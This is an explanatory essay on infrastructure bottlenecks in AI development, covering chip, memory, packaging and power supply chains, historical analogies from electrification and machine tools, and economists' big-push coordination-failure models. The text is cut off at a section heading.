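# Infrastructure bottlenecks in AI development and the role of coordination failure

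## What has to be built for AI to advance

An infrastructure bottleneck in artificial intelligence (AI) is a shortage of one physical input, such as chips, memory, buildings or electricity, that limits how much computing AI developers can do even when they have enough of everything else. Several such shortages have occurred one after another since 2023, and people disagree about why. Some blame coordination failure, in which each company's investment is reasonable given what it expects the others to do, but all would gain if they could commit to acting together. Others argue that every large technical system grows unevenly, that suppliers are right to be cautious, or that construction time and public consent determine the pace regardless of what investors do. Judging these explanations requires knowing something about what the companies are building, who supplies each part and how long each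 part takes.

### Why AI needs so much hardware

Today's AI systems are neural networks, which consist of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network predicts, for example, the next word of a sentence. A computer compares the prediction with the actual word, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this over enormous bodies of text. Most of this work is multiplying large arrays of numbers. A conventional processor would take far too long doing these calculations one after another, but a graphics chip, first developed for video games, does a great many at once.

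In *AI's Scale* (2026), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie dates the turn toward scale to 2012. That year AlexNet, an image-recognition network running on two Nvidia graphics chips in a student's bedroom, won the field's main contest with an error rate 40% below that of its best conventional rival. The computation used to train a leading model has since grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, a research institute MacKenzie cites. At the lower rate, that is a 64-fold increase in three years.

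Developers keep paying for this because bigger training runs have, so far, reliably produced better models. The returns do diminish. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it, and a logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input doubles. If Altman is right, a developer that wants steady gains has to keep multiplying its hardware, since adding a fixed amount each year would buy less and less. (MacKenzie notes that this is an empirical pattern, which may break down.)

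Besides training, AI developers need computing power for experiments, the many smaller runs in which researchers try out a new design or training method before committing a large machine to it. Every answer a model gives a user also takes computation, so the amount needed to serve customers rises with their number and with how much each of them asks for. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, who chairs the Taiwanese chipmaker, said that the shift from models that answer queries to agents that carry out tasks had brought another step up in demand. Much the same hardware can do all of this work, so a developer that runs short of chips has to choose between serving customers and developing its next model.

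### One chip, from factory to use

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips, such as Nvidia's recent Blackwell, and pay other companies to make them. Production begins with leading-edge logic, the most advanced processor circuitry, which does the arithmetic. A factory, or "fab", prints the circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers, then cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC produces about 90% of the world's advanced logic. TSMC makes the dies for an AI chip roughly 16 weeks before the finished product ships.

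The arithmetic units would sit idle without a fast supply of data, so Blackwell also carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips piled on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate this market. SK hynix has nearly half of it, according to figures from the bank Nomura in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, according to S&P Global's (2026) summary of a memory maker's briefing.

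Joining logic to memory is a separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring with much denser connections than conventional packaging allows. This step happens about eight weeks before shipment, and TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity. Testing comes next, and it has become slow enough to matter. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Nvidia's previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

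Assemblers mount the finished chips on circuit boards, add conventional processors, storage and networking equipment, and fit everything into racks of servers. This stage has more suppliers, but some parts are still scarce. *Broadcom sounds the alarm as chip demand is pushing TSMC* (Jacobs, 2026) quotes a Broadcom manager who described a limited supply of lasers and said circuit-board makers in both Taiwan and China were at the edge of their capacity.

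The racks go into a data centre, a warehouse with cooling and heavy electrical equipment. The main builders are some AI developers and the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks sites through satellite images and permits, finds that the largest take under two years to go from empty land to operation.

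The last requirement is electricity, which comes from the public grid or from on-site generators. A gas-fired plant being built near Homer City, Pennsylvania, largely to meet demand from data centres, will generate 4.4 gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts), slightly more than Scotland's peak winter demand. No company dominates electricity worldwide as TSMC dominates logic chips, but in any one place a developer usually has to deal with a single grid operator and join its queue of projects awaiting approval.

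The table gives lead times, the time from a decision to build or order something until it works. Chip components have two lead times, one for an existing factory to process an order and one for adding factory capacity.

| Part | Main suppliers | Lead time, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC (about 90%) | About 16 weeks before shipment on existing lines; three to five years for a new fab at full output |
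| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | At least 8 weeks before shipment for buyers with an allocation; SK hynix effectively sold out through 2029 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 8 weeks before shipment on existing lines; up to 8 months just to receive tools for new ones |
| Servers | Many assemblers and parts makers | Lengthening, with boards and lasers scarce |
| Data centre | Hyperscalers, AI developers | Under two years for the largest sites |
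| Power supply | Local utilities and grid operators; on-site generators | Varies by place; often several years for a new grid connection |

Wei said in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. A company that decided to build one today would get its full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. The extra capacity now on its way comes from earlier decisions. TSMC has nearly 20 plants in progress, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026). Its new 3-nanometre fabs (the number labels the manufacturing generation) should start volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of that year, and in Japan and at a second Tainan site in 2028.

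In the meantime, TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work and getting more wafers out of its existing fabs. Packaging can also grow faster than logic. Industry estimates cited by Tom's Hardware put CoWoS packaging capacity above 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027.

Chipmakers also have to wait for their manufacturing equipment. Machines that etch wafers and deposit thin films on them now take about 12 months to arrive, according to TrendForce. In July, TSMC's finance chief told investors that the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. A senior TSMC executive later said that by that same month, the company's expected need for equipment had reached 1.9 times its original estimate. Both statements can be true, but the second is less reassuring.

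### The minimum rule

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input whose shortage limits total output now, so that more of any other input adds little or nothing. An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Measure every input by the gigawatts of working AI chips it could support, and suppose that in some year the world has packaging for 9 GW, memory for 7, logic for 10 and electricity for 8. Every working chip needs all four, so the amount that can run is the smallest of the numbers:

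min(9, 7, 10, 8) = 7 GW

Memory is the bottleneck because there is only enough for 7 GW of working chips, while there is enough electricity for 8 GW, packaging for 9 and logic for 10. Adding logic or another power station would therefore not raise output. If memory makers expanded to 12 GW, output would rise only to 8 GW, where electricity becomes the limit, and the other 4 GW of new memory capacity would have no use until somebody else built more. Adding plenty of electricity would raise output to 9 GW, where packaging becomes the limit, and adding packaging as well would raise it to 10 GW, where logic becomes the limit.

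Economists call inputs like these complements, because each is worth more when the others are available. The return on a memory plant therefore depends on whether investors in other industries finish their power lines and packaging plants in time, and their returns depend on the memory plant.

When an analyst on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) asked how TSMC allowed for delays in data centres and power, Wei replied that the company checks the progress of AI data centres, down to the buildings and the racks, to make sure that its chips will not end up in inventory. By October, according to NOWnews, TSMC had sent teams to the United States to check on construction and power supply at the cloud companies. Wei called the feedback very positive.

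Real production is more flexible than the example, partly because the proportions of inputs can change. Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than double the 141 on its H200, so the same memory supply equips fewer than half as many B300s. A designer facing a memory shortage could in principle use less memory per chip. Companies can also draw down stocks or find another way around a shortage. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed the prospect of a rival packaging technology meeting some of the demand. The minimum rule therefore works best over a year or two, when designs are settled and factories are already built, and less well over a decade.

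### One company's shortage and everyone's

A cloud company that cannot get enough chips can offer more money or commit earlier, but the chips it gains would otherwise have gone to a competitor, which then faces the shortage. A system-wide constraint is a shortage that no single company's spending can end, because outbidding others only redistributes the same supply. Confusing a company's shortage with a system-wide one leads to bad inferences, because a company that has solved its supply problem may truthfully report that chips are no obstacle while the industry as a whole runs no more chips than before.

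Whether outbidding helps AI as a whole depends on how much of an input goes to other uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) treats logic as a softer constraint than memory or packaging for this reason. By one Epoch estimate, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. In the explorer, their CoWoS share falls to 80–85% as TSMC expanded. Phones, PCs and networking gear used most of the rest of the logic, so AI companies could get more wafers by paying more than phone makers would, whereas for HBM they were bidding almost entirely against each other.

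AI companies are running out of chip capacity to take from other buyers. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. Moving a quarter of the smartphone wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips, provided there was enough memory for them. Once AI has taken most of the smartphone capacity, only new fabs can end the shortage.

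Memory makers can do something similar by switching production lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but they lose more than three bits of ordinary DRAM for each bit of HBM they gain. This reduces the supply for computers and phones, and Wei said in April that higher memory prices were already softening those markets.

Price only partly determines who gets scarce supply. Wei says that TSMC does not play favourites among its customers, and that a sudden fourfold or fivefold price rise would put them out of business. Buyers instead get ahead by booking supply in advance, and Jacobs describes agreements that reserve part of a supplier's output for three to four years. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, which would add to total supply only once the lines are running.

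### The present scale

Component spending by the four big designers rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* counts only the cost of making the chips, leaving out networking, cooling, power equipment, buildings and land. American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. In June Epoch AI projected that capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as factories and data centres) by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

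Suppliers are also spending heavily. In October, TSMC left its 2026 budget unchanged at $60–64 billion (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), compared with $101 billion spent over the previous three years combined. Even so, SK hynix (2026) expects memory demand to exceed supply through 2030, partly because new plants take so long to build. Some customers want contracts longer than the current five-year maximum (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026).

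Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State (31 GW). Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the maximum power rating of each, then by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and everything else in the building. Actual consumption would have been lower, since chips seldom all run at full power at once. But the estimate is nearly a year old, and growth since then has been fast. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would grow about twelvefold in three years, which Wei says is the minimum time needed to build a fab and bring it to full output.

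## The historical view: the slowest part holds back the whole system

Historians of technology treat a mismatch like the one between data centres and chip factories as normal in a large technical system, a network of machines, firms, rules and users that works only as a whole. Different people build the parts, and the parts improve at different speeds, so at any moment one of them lags and holds back the others. On this view, a shortage can arise even if no investor has made a mistake. The view comes mainly from the historian Thomas Hughes, whose *Networks of Power* (1983) follows the spread of electricity through Western societies from 1880 to 1930.

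### How systems grow

Thomas Edison's light bulb was useless without a generator, cables, meters and a company to run them. He set out to make all of it, "each adapted for use with every other, and all forming a comprehensive system", a quotation that Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron* takes from Thomas Hughes. Hughes calls people like Edison system builders. They assemble organisations, loans and laws as well as machines, and Daniel Little's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) stresses how much social and political influences shaped what they built.

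As a system grows, some part of it falls behind. Hughes called such parts reverse salients, which he defined in 1987 as "components in the system that have fallen behind or are out of phase" (quoted in Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes*). In military usage, a salient is a forward bulge in an army's front line, so a reverse salient is a section that lags behind. Hughes preferred the term to "bottleneck", which seemed to him too rigid an image for such uneven and complicated change.

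A bottleneck is whatever limits output now, while a part becomes a reverse salient only when people want more from the system than that part allows. For example, a cable that serves all of a company's current customers becomes a reverse salient when the company wants to reach customers farther away. Scholars have since applied "reverse salient" to technical parts, such as the gyroscopes that limited the accuracy of ballistic missiles, and to institutions, such as the copyright agencies that held up the sale of music to phones in Japan and South Korea.

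Builders then restate the lag as what Hughes calls critical problems, which are questions narrow enough for an engineer, a lawyer or a banker to answer. For example, "distribution costs too much" gives an engineer little to work on, so builders ask how to carry the same power on less copper.

Each solution adds equipment and brings in more staff, lenders and customers with a stake in the system. Hughes calls the resulting inertia momentum. A society can steer a young technology fairly easily, but a mature one is harder to steer. *Momentum*, an essay on the concept, points out that large systems also absorb the things they depend on. Big companies, for example, buy their smaller suppliers and try to control their workers' unions. Momentum does not last for ever, though. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, adds later phases to Hughes's scheme for mature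 systems.

### Edison's copper problem

The distribution of direct current, which flows one way, is Hughes's best-known reverse salient, and a little arithmetic explains why it lagged. Electric power equals voltage times current. The power that a wire wastes as heat equals the square of the current times the wire's resistance. Suppose a station delivers 11 kilowatts at 110 volts, roughly what the lamps needed, through wires with a total resistance of 0.1 ohms:

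current = 11,000 ÷ 110 = 100 amps

loss = 100² × 0.1 = 1,000 watts

If customers are four times as far away, the wire has four times the resistance and the loss rises to 4,000 watts. The company can keep the loss at 1,000 watts by using wire with four times the cross-sectional area, but that wire is also four times as long, so it needs sixteen times as much copper. In practice, Edison's direct current reached about a mile, according to the Corporation for National Research Initiatives.

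Edison reduced the cost of copper with the three-wire system. Two 110-volt generators ran in series, with one wire from each end and a third from the point between them. Each lamp sat between the middle wire and an outer one and received 110 volts, while the outer wires were 220 volts apart. When the lamps on the two sides balanced, the middle wire carried no current and the outer wires carried half the former current. Each wire could then have a quarter of the old cross-section for the same loss, so the three wires together contained 37.5% of the copper in the original two. Edison also tried storage batteries and different arrangements of generators. These measures reduced the problem but did not solve it, because the lamps still needed about 110 volts.

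Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, let the lines run at a higher voltage than customers received. A transformer can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again near the customer, but transformers do not work on steady direct current. A diagram in Hughes's *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of his later book *American Genesis*, shows 2,000 volts on the lines and 110 in the city. At 2,000 volts, the same 11 kilowatts need only 5.5 amps, and the same wires waste about 3 watts instead of 1,000. A rival system solved the problem that Edison's engineers could only reduce. Hughes sees this as a general pattern in which a critical problem that builders cannot solve within the old system becomes the basis of a new one.

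Alternating current was soon held back by its lack of a good motor. Frank Sprague was selling reliable direct-current motors from 1885, but Nikola Tesla did not invent the alternating-current induction motor until 1888, and Westinghouse began selling it four years later, as the economic historian Warren Devine recounts in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Even then, operators could not vary the induction motor's speed without impairing its performance, and nearly all industrial motors ran on direct current until after 1900.

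By that time many cities had direct-current networks serving customers. Engineers kept these networks and connected them to large alternating-current stations with converters, which change one kind of current into the other. *What's Old Is New Again*, an essay on the lessons of Hughes's book for energy policy, credits this combined "universal system" with limiting the losses of cities that had already invested heavily. Converters thus helped relieve the bottleneck, along with the better technology of alternating current.

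### Insull's idle generators

Longer lines let a single station serve more people, which turned attention to the cost of the station. Nobody could store electricity economically, so a company needed enough generators for its busiest moment and paid interest on them even when demand was low. Samuel Insull, Edison's former personal secretary, took over a small Chicago utility in 1892 and made this problem his main concern. Utilities track it with the load factor, which is average output divided by maximum output over some period.

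The cheapest way to supply more electricity was to run generators that were standing idle. As a hypothetical example, if each kilowatt of generating capacity costs $100 a year in interest, then at a load factor of 25% it produces 8,760 hours × 0.25 = 2,190 kilowatt-hours a year, and interest adds 4.6 cents to the cost of each one. At 50%, interest adds 2.3 cents.

Insull therefore offered lower rates to customers who would use power at other hours, such as chemical plants, which needed few workers and could run all night. Edison's company had earlier promoted motors for the same reason, since factories used them by day and lamps burned in the evening. In 1909 Insull opened an "Electric Shop" in Chicago, with domestic appliances on the ground floor and industrial motors below. A large territory is more likely than a small one to contain customers with different hours, and Hughes thinks historians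 underrate this as a reason why systems expand. Promoting new uses of power could also create a new peak, as air conditioners did on hot summer afternoons after the Second World War.

Insull's steam turbines created both political and financial problems. A turbine concentrated far more power in one place than the old steam engines had, so each station had to serve a larger area. Insull used his political influence in Chicago to enlarge the company's franchise, then argued for state rather than city regulation, which let the network spread to the borders of Illinois. A friendly brokerage firm sold the bonds that paid for the expansion.

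By the mid-1920s Insull controlled nearly $3 billion of utility property, which supplied about an eighth of the electricity and gas Americans used. The holding companies began to collapse in the Great Depression, after years when, as Hughes writes, finance had always seemed available and markets insatiable. Insull is an imperfect precedent for AI in another way, because he had authority over the generators, the customers' rates and much of the finance, and could treat them as a single problem, while in AI that authority is spread across many companies.

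### Imbalances that steer invention

Hughes's builders knew where to direct their effort because the lag was visible. The economist Nathan Rosenberg had already made a similar point about inventors in *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969). Firms always want to cut costs, so Rosenberg argues that this motive cannot explain why they work on one problem rather than another at a particular time. In his account, an imbalance between machines that depend on each other directs them to a particular problem. He calls the resulting chains of improvements "compulsive sequences".

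The standard example is the English cotton industry. John Kay's flying shuttle sped up weaving, so spinners could not keep up. Inventors then sped up spinning, which left too few weavers for all the yarn until Edmund Cartwright's power loom ended the shortage.

Machine tools are a better-documented case. In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited cutting tools of a new alloy, high-speed steel, that took heavy cuts at 80 to 100 feet a minute, compared with a previous maximum of 18 to 22. Existing lathes could not stand the strain or run fast enough, so the new steel was of little use until manufacturers had redesigned the frames, gears and controls. The gear-changing devices they developed for the new speeds went further than necessary, letting an operator change speed by moving a lever, which was useful whatever the tool was made of.

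Rosenberg also asks who can notice an imbalance. In a factory, people who understood the machinery saw its problems every day. A farmer with a soil or livestock problem usually lacked the training to solve it, and many such problems went unsolved until agricultural colleges and new professions appeared. A shortage therefore attracts inventive effort only where somebody can both see it and work on it, which qualifies the optimistic reading of his examples. He concedes that historical examples alone prove nothing. If we choose cases because an imbalance led to an invention, we cannot learn from them how often an imbalance did not.

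### Why factories waited for the electric motor

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) examined why the gains from electricity arrived so slowly. Around 1900, two decades after Edison's lamp, electric motors supplied about 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Only about 3% of homes had electric light at the turn of the century, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, which takes the figure from David's paper.

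Devine describes what had to change. In a steam-powered factory one engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of every ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Machines stood in rows beneath the shafts, wherever that put them in the order of work. All the shafting turned all day, however few machines were in use, and turning it consumed between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Electrification then went through three arrangements:

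- Electric line shaft drive, from the 1880s: a motor replaced the steam engine, and everything else stayed.
- Group drive, from the 1890s: several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so a department could shut down on its own.
- Unit drive, the usual method by the 1920s: each machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

The large gains came with unit drive. Managers could place machines in the order of production, install overhead cranes where the belts had been, and expand without rehanging shafts. Factories commonly reported 20–30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. But unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, and machines built to take a motor. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for motors.

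Owners also had a sound reason to wait. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Gavin Wright attribute much of the delay to the unprofitability of replacing plants that still worked. Suppose, for illustration, that an owner can make goods for $90 a unit in an old factory that is already paid for. A new electric factory would make them for $75 a unit, plus $25 a unit to cover construction, so the owner does better to keep the old one. A newcomer has to build a factory either way. An old-style one would add $20 a unit for construction, bringing the total to $110, so the newcomer chooses the electric one at $100. Electric factories therefore spread mostly at the rate that firms built new plants.

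When they did build, in the 1920s, manufacturing productivity grew much faster. Output per unit of capital and labour had grown by less than 1% a year for about thirty years, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Electricity was one of several causes. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, hourly industrial wages rose by 50–70% relative to other prices in a decade, and employers reorganised work around a scarcer and more settled workforce. Utilities had also become cheaper and more dependable suppliers. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of these separate developments, so the removal of one obstacle does not explain all of it.

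### How shortages spread

These histories suggest three mechanisms. One is that relieving a bottleneck exposes the next. Faster weaving made yarn scarce, faster spinning made weavers scarce, and turbines made Insull's territory too small. In the earlier hypothetical example, extra memory helped only until electricity became the limit. Anyone who judges an investment by the size of the shortage it addresses will tend to overestimate the return, because another limit may soon take over.

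Shortages also spread when a growing system takes a scarce input from other uses. A utility that tried to quadruple its range with thicker wire would have needed sixteen times the copper, from the same mines that supplied everybody else. Vannuccini and Prytkova note that companies drew professors and graduate students out of universities as AI became commercial. The switch in production from ordinary memory to HBM likewise takes supply from other buyers. Those buyers may have no connection to the system that caused the shortage, and taking their supply eases that system's shortage only while they have some left to give up.

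The least visible mechanism works through expectations, since a sensible supplier expands only as far as it expects the tightest part to allow. Few toolmakers would redesign a lathe around a motor while most of their customers still had shafts, and an owner had less reason to remove the shafts while lathes came with pulleys. In the earlier example, suppose logic makers, packaging makers and power companies all expect memory to stay at 7 gigawatts. None of them has reason to expand beyond 7, and their spare capacity disappears as demand grows each year. If memory makers then unexpectedly expand to 12, output does not rise.

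Someone can break such a standoff by taking on the other side's cost. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers, with free engineering and installation. The claim that investors fail to coordinate is based on economists' formal models of investments that depend on each other in this way. The historical cases do not establish that claim, because a toolmaker who waits for customers may be judging demand correctly.

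### AI as a large technical system

Economists more often compare AI with electricity by calling both general-purpose technologies. In the usual definition, such a technology has uses across the economy, keeps improving, and makes invention more productive in the industries that adopt it. Vannuccini and Prytkova argue that this is the wrong model for AI because it describes a single component, like an electric motor, that one industry supplies to many others. AI consists of hardware, algorithms and data, each with its own suppliers and pace of development, and the industries that use it need improvements in different parts at once. Makers of self-driving cars want more accurate algorithms and chips that use less battery power. Drug companies want algorithms whose results can be explained, and access to medical data that privacy rules restrict.

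They also argue that AI is not pervasive. In 2019 AI jobs made up no more than 2.4% of postings in any American sector, and in a survey covering 2017 only 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning. This evidence is out of date because it predates the chatbots that brought AI to a mass public. They also saw AI as still a layer on top of existing software, which seemed much more plausible in 2021 than it does now.

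The argument from structure has held up better. They say that a general-purpose technology is delayed mostly by users who have to reorganise, as factory owners did with electricity, while AI is delayed mostly by producers who cannot get enough data, hardware or skilled people. The shortages of chips and memory fit that description. But the contrast with electricity is less sharp than they suggest, because David and Wright found supply-side delays in electrification too.

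Viewing AI as a large technical system also means that investors and governments should look for the part that is holding back the rest. Until somebody attends to that part, spending more on better models may achieve little. Vannuccini and Prytkova warn that treating AI in isolation from the rest of the system can misdirect investment.

### Three tests of the historical view

Reverse salients are harder to identify at the time than in hindsight, as Vannuccini and Prytkova's 2021 list shows. They named scarce and poorly organised data, a shortage of skills, chips whose design did not suit modern AI, a confusing mix of programming tools, and algorithms that each did only one job. They were right to include hardware, but they worried about chip design, whereas the shortages that followed were of manufacturing capacity. Their discussion of reverse salients does not mention high-bandwidth memory,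 advanced packaging or grid connections. General-purpose language models have since made their point about single-purpose algorithms out of date.

Engineers a century earlier did no better as a group. Many factory owners bought electric motors because salesmen promised savings of 20–60% on coal, but energy was only about 0.5–3% of production costs, and the real gain came from rearranging the factory. The engineer H. C. Spaulding had identified the long shafts as the problem in 1891, but his correct diagnosis was hard to tell apart from the others. In 1926 a General Electric specialist still found it difficult to say whether group or unit drive was better without knowing all the operating conditions.

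A part of a system can also be a reverse salient only in relation to the system's goal, and electric companies had different goals. Insull sold cheap power to the mass of Chicagoans, Berlin's utility concentrated on industry and transport, and London's companies sold light as a luxury at a high profit. A network too expensive for poor households was therefore a serious problem for Insull but hardly one for a London company that lit hotels. Vannuccini and Prytkova suggest that AI's goal is to automate decisions that people now make, but they admit that this may not yet be clear to everyone involved.

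The difficulty is greater for AI's shortages because the companies involved have different goals. A developer that wants to train the largest possible model thinks the memory maker has fallen behind, while the memory maker wants steady profits and may think its capacity is about right. Hughes's vocabulary describes the shortage from the developer's side and doesn't give a way to decide which company should change.

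Past cases also don't show how long a bottleneck will take to clear. Eugène Houdry, a French engineer, visited Indianapolis and Ford's Detroit plant in 1922 and concluded that American cars were excellent but their petrol was poor. He found a suitable catalyst in 1927, but Standard Oil of New Jersey turned the process down, and the petrol did not reach service stations until 1936. Two years later, Standard Oil and its allies organised about a thousand scientists and engineers to improve on the process. The table compares this case with others from Rosenberg and Devine.

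| System | Part that lagged | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Bessemer's new gun, 1854 | Cast iron too weak to fire it safely | Bessemer's first patent on a stronger metal | About 3 weeks |
| Machine tools after 1900 | Frames and gears too weak for high-speed steel | Heavier, redesigned machines | About 10 years |
| Car engines | Petrol | Houdry's process in service stations | 14 years from his diagnosis |
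| Electric factories | Buildings and machines laid out for shafts | Unit drive became the usual method | About 40 years from the first factory motor |
| Body armour against firearms | Plate that could stop a bullet was too heavy to wear | Infantry gave up armour | No relief |

The three weeks produced only a patent, and large-scale steelmaking took much longer. Factories were slow to change for a different reason. The motor already existed, but thousands of owners had equipment that still worked and waited for it to wear out. A shoe factory in Maine was still running on line shafts in 1962.

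## The view that investors fail to coordinate

Toolmakers and factory owners each had reason to wait for the other before switching to electric motors. Since the 1940s, economists have studied when this kind of waiting leaves everyone worse off. They go further than the historians' account of uneven growth by arguing that part of a system can lag even when firms know how to build it and would all profit from having it, because each is afraid to build first. If AI is short of chips and memory for that reason, an agreement to build together could end the shortages without any technical advance.

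### The big push

The theory began with a wartime plan for a region where about a quarter of the 100–110 million people were unemployed or underemployed. In *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, Rosenstein-Rodan (1943) considered what would happen if 20,000 of them left the land to work in a large shoe factory. If they spent all their wages on shoes, they would buy 90% of the factory's output (assuming a 10% profit). In practice they would spend most of their wages on other things, so the factory would need other customers. But if a million people went to work in many industries at once, making the things that such workers buy, each industry's workers would be customers for the others. Rosenstein-Rodan counted this as a cost saving because it reduced the risk of not being able to sell. According to *The Making of a Development Economist*, the paper was the first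 full statement of what economists call the "big push".

His remedy was to plan the region's whole industry "like one huge firm or trust". He illustrated the reason with an example from the economist Allyn Young. One company abandons a plan for a new Tube line because it would earn too little from fares. Another company buys the land and houses along the route before building the same line, and the rise in their value more than covers the shortfall.

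Young doubted that such gains should count, because houses in the districts people left would lose value. Rosenstein-Rodan replied that farmland in Eastern Europe would not lose value when surplus workers moved away. Young's doubt also applies to AI, because some of the memory AI developers gain is memory that phone and computer makers lose.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) formalized the idea in *Industrialization and the Big Push* and found that it works only under stricter conditions than the early writers had supposed. A hypothetical economy with many industries, each with 100 workers, shows why. A worker making goods by hand earns a wage of 1 and produces one unit, which sells for 1, so people spend 100 on each industry's product. A factory doubles each worker's output, but setting it up takes the labour of 60 workers.

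If one industry builds a factory, it still sells 100 units. It pays 50 workers to make them and 60 to set up the factory, so it loses 10. If every industry builds one, only 40 of every 100 workers are left to make goods. They make 80 units, wages come to 100, and each factory loses 20, so the loss is larger when all the industries build together. A factory in this economy helps other industries only through the profits its owners spend, so a factory that loses money reduces demand for their goods.

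The result changes if factories have to pay more to attract people from the land. Suppose the factory wage is 1.2 and setting up takes 36 workers. A lone factory needs 86 workers to make the 100 units it can sell, so it pays 103.2 in wages and loses 3.2. If all industries build, each has 64 workers left after setup, who make 128 units. Each factory then pays 120 in wages and makes a profit of 8. The higher wages cause the difference, because even a factory that is losing money raises its workers' incomes, and they spend the extra money on other factories' goods.

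This economy has two equilibria, meaning situations in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In one nobody builds, and in the other everybody does. A big push moves the economy from the poorer equilibrium to the richer one.

"Industrialization and the Big Push" also includes a model in which firms invest now and earn later, so each firm's decision depends on how much the others will add to future spending. Optimism can then be self-fulfilling. The paper quotes the historian John Sawyer, who thought that nineteenth-century American businessmen had overestimated their prospects so widely that their joint investment made the estimates come true. But the model can have two equilibria without the high-investment one being better, because building may use up labour when it is most valuable and leave the economy worse off than if no firm had invested.

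### The railway nobody builds

Most of this theory concerns poor countries with small home markets. TSMC sells to the whole world, so its sales depend little on what factory workers at home buy. Murphy and colleagues' last model, of a railway that many industries share, is closer to AI because it also applies to an economy open to trade.

Suppose half the factories cost 60 to set up and half cost 70. Each will earn 100 from later sales if every industry builds, but only 50 if it builds alone. None can sell its goods without the railway. The railway's owner cannot tell the cheap factories from the expensive ones, so it has to charge them all the same fee. It can charge at most 30 without driving out the factories that cost 70.

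If the railway costs 32 per factory served, nobody will build it, although it would create an average of 35 of value per factory (40 for the cheap ones and 30 for the others). If it costs 25 per factory, it pays for itself as long as every industry builds. But a factory that builds alone loses at least 10 even with a free railway, so each will wait for the others. A railway company that fears having no customers may then refuse to start, and without a railway nobody builds the factories either.

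Murphy and colleagues conclude that a subsidy for the railway might not be enough, because the railway could end up with no traffic unless its users also invest. The problem can be solved without intervention if users are very optimistic, or if one of them is large enough to cover the fixed cost, as coffee growers were in Colombia in the 1880s. AI suppliers also have large customers. Four chip designers buy most of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, so a supplier has to persuade only them rather than a whole economy.

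Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg applied the argument about factories to inventions in *General Purpose Technologies: Engines of Growth?* (1995). They describe one industry that keeps improving a basic technology, such as semiconductors, and many others that invent uses for it. Better chips make it more worthwhile to invent uses, and more uses make it more worthwhile to improve the chips. Neither side collects the whole benefit its work brings to the other, so both do too little. The industries that use chips also help one another without being paid, because each new use raises the demand that finances the next chip.

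Chipmakers and software companies each have to guess how quickly the other will progress. A software company that expects slow chips will not write programs that need fast ones, which confirms the chipmaker's low estimate of demand. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe the result as "too little, too late". A large, predictable buyer can help, as American military and space agencies did for early microchips.

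### A game with two firms, then six

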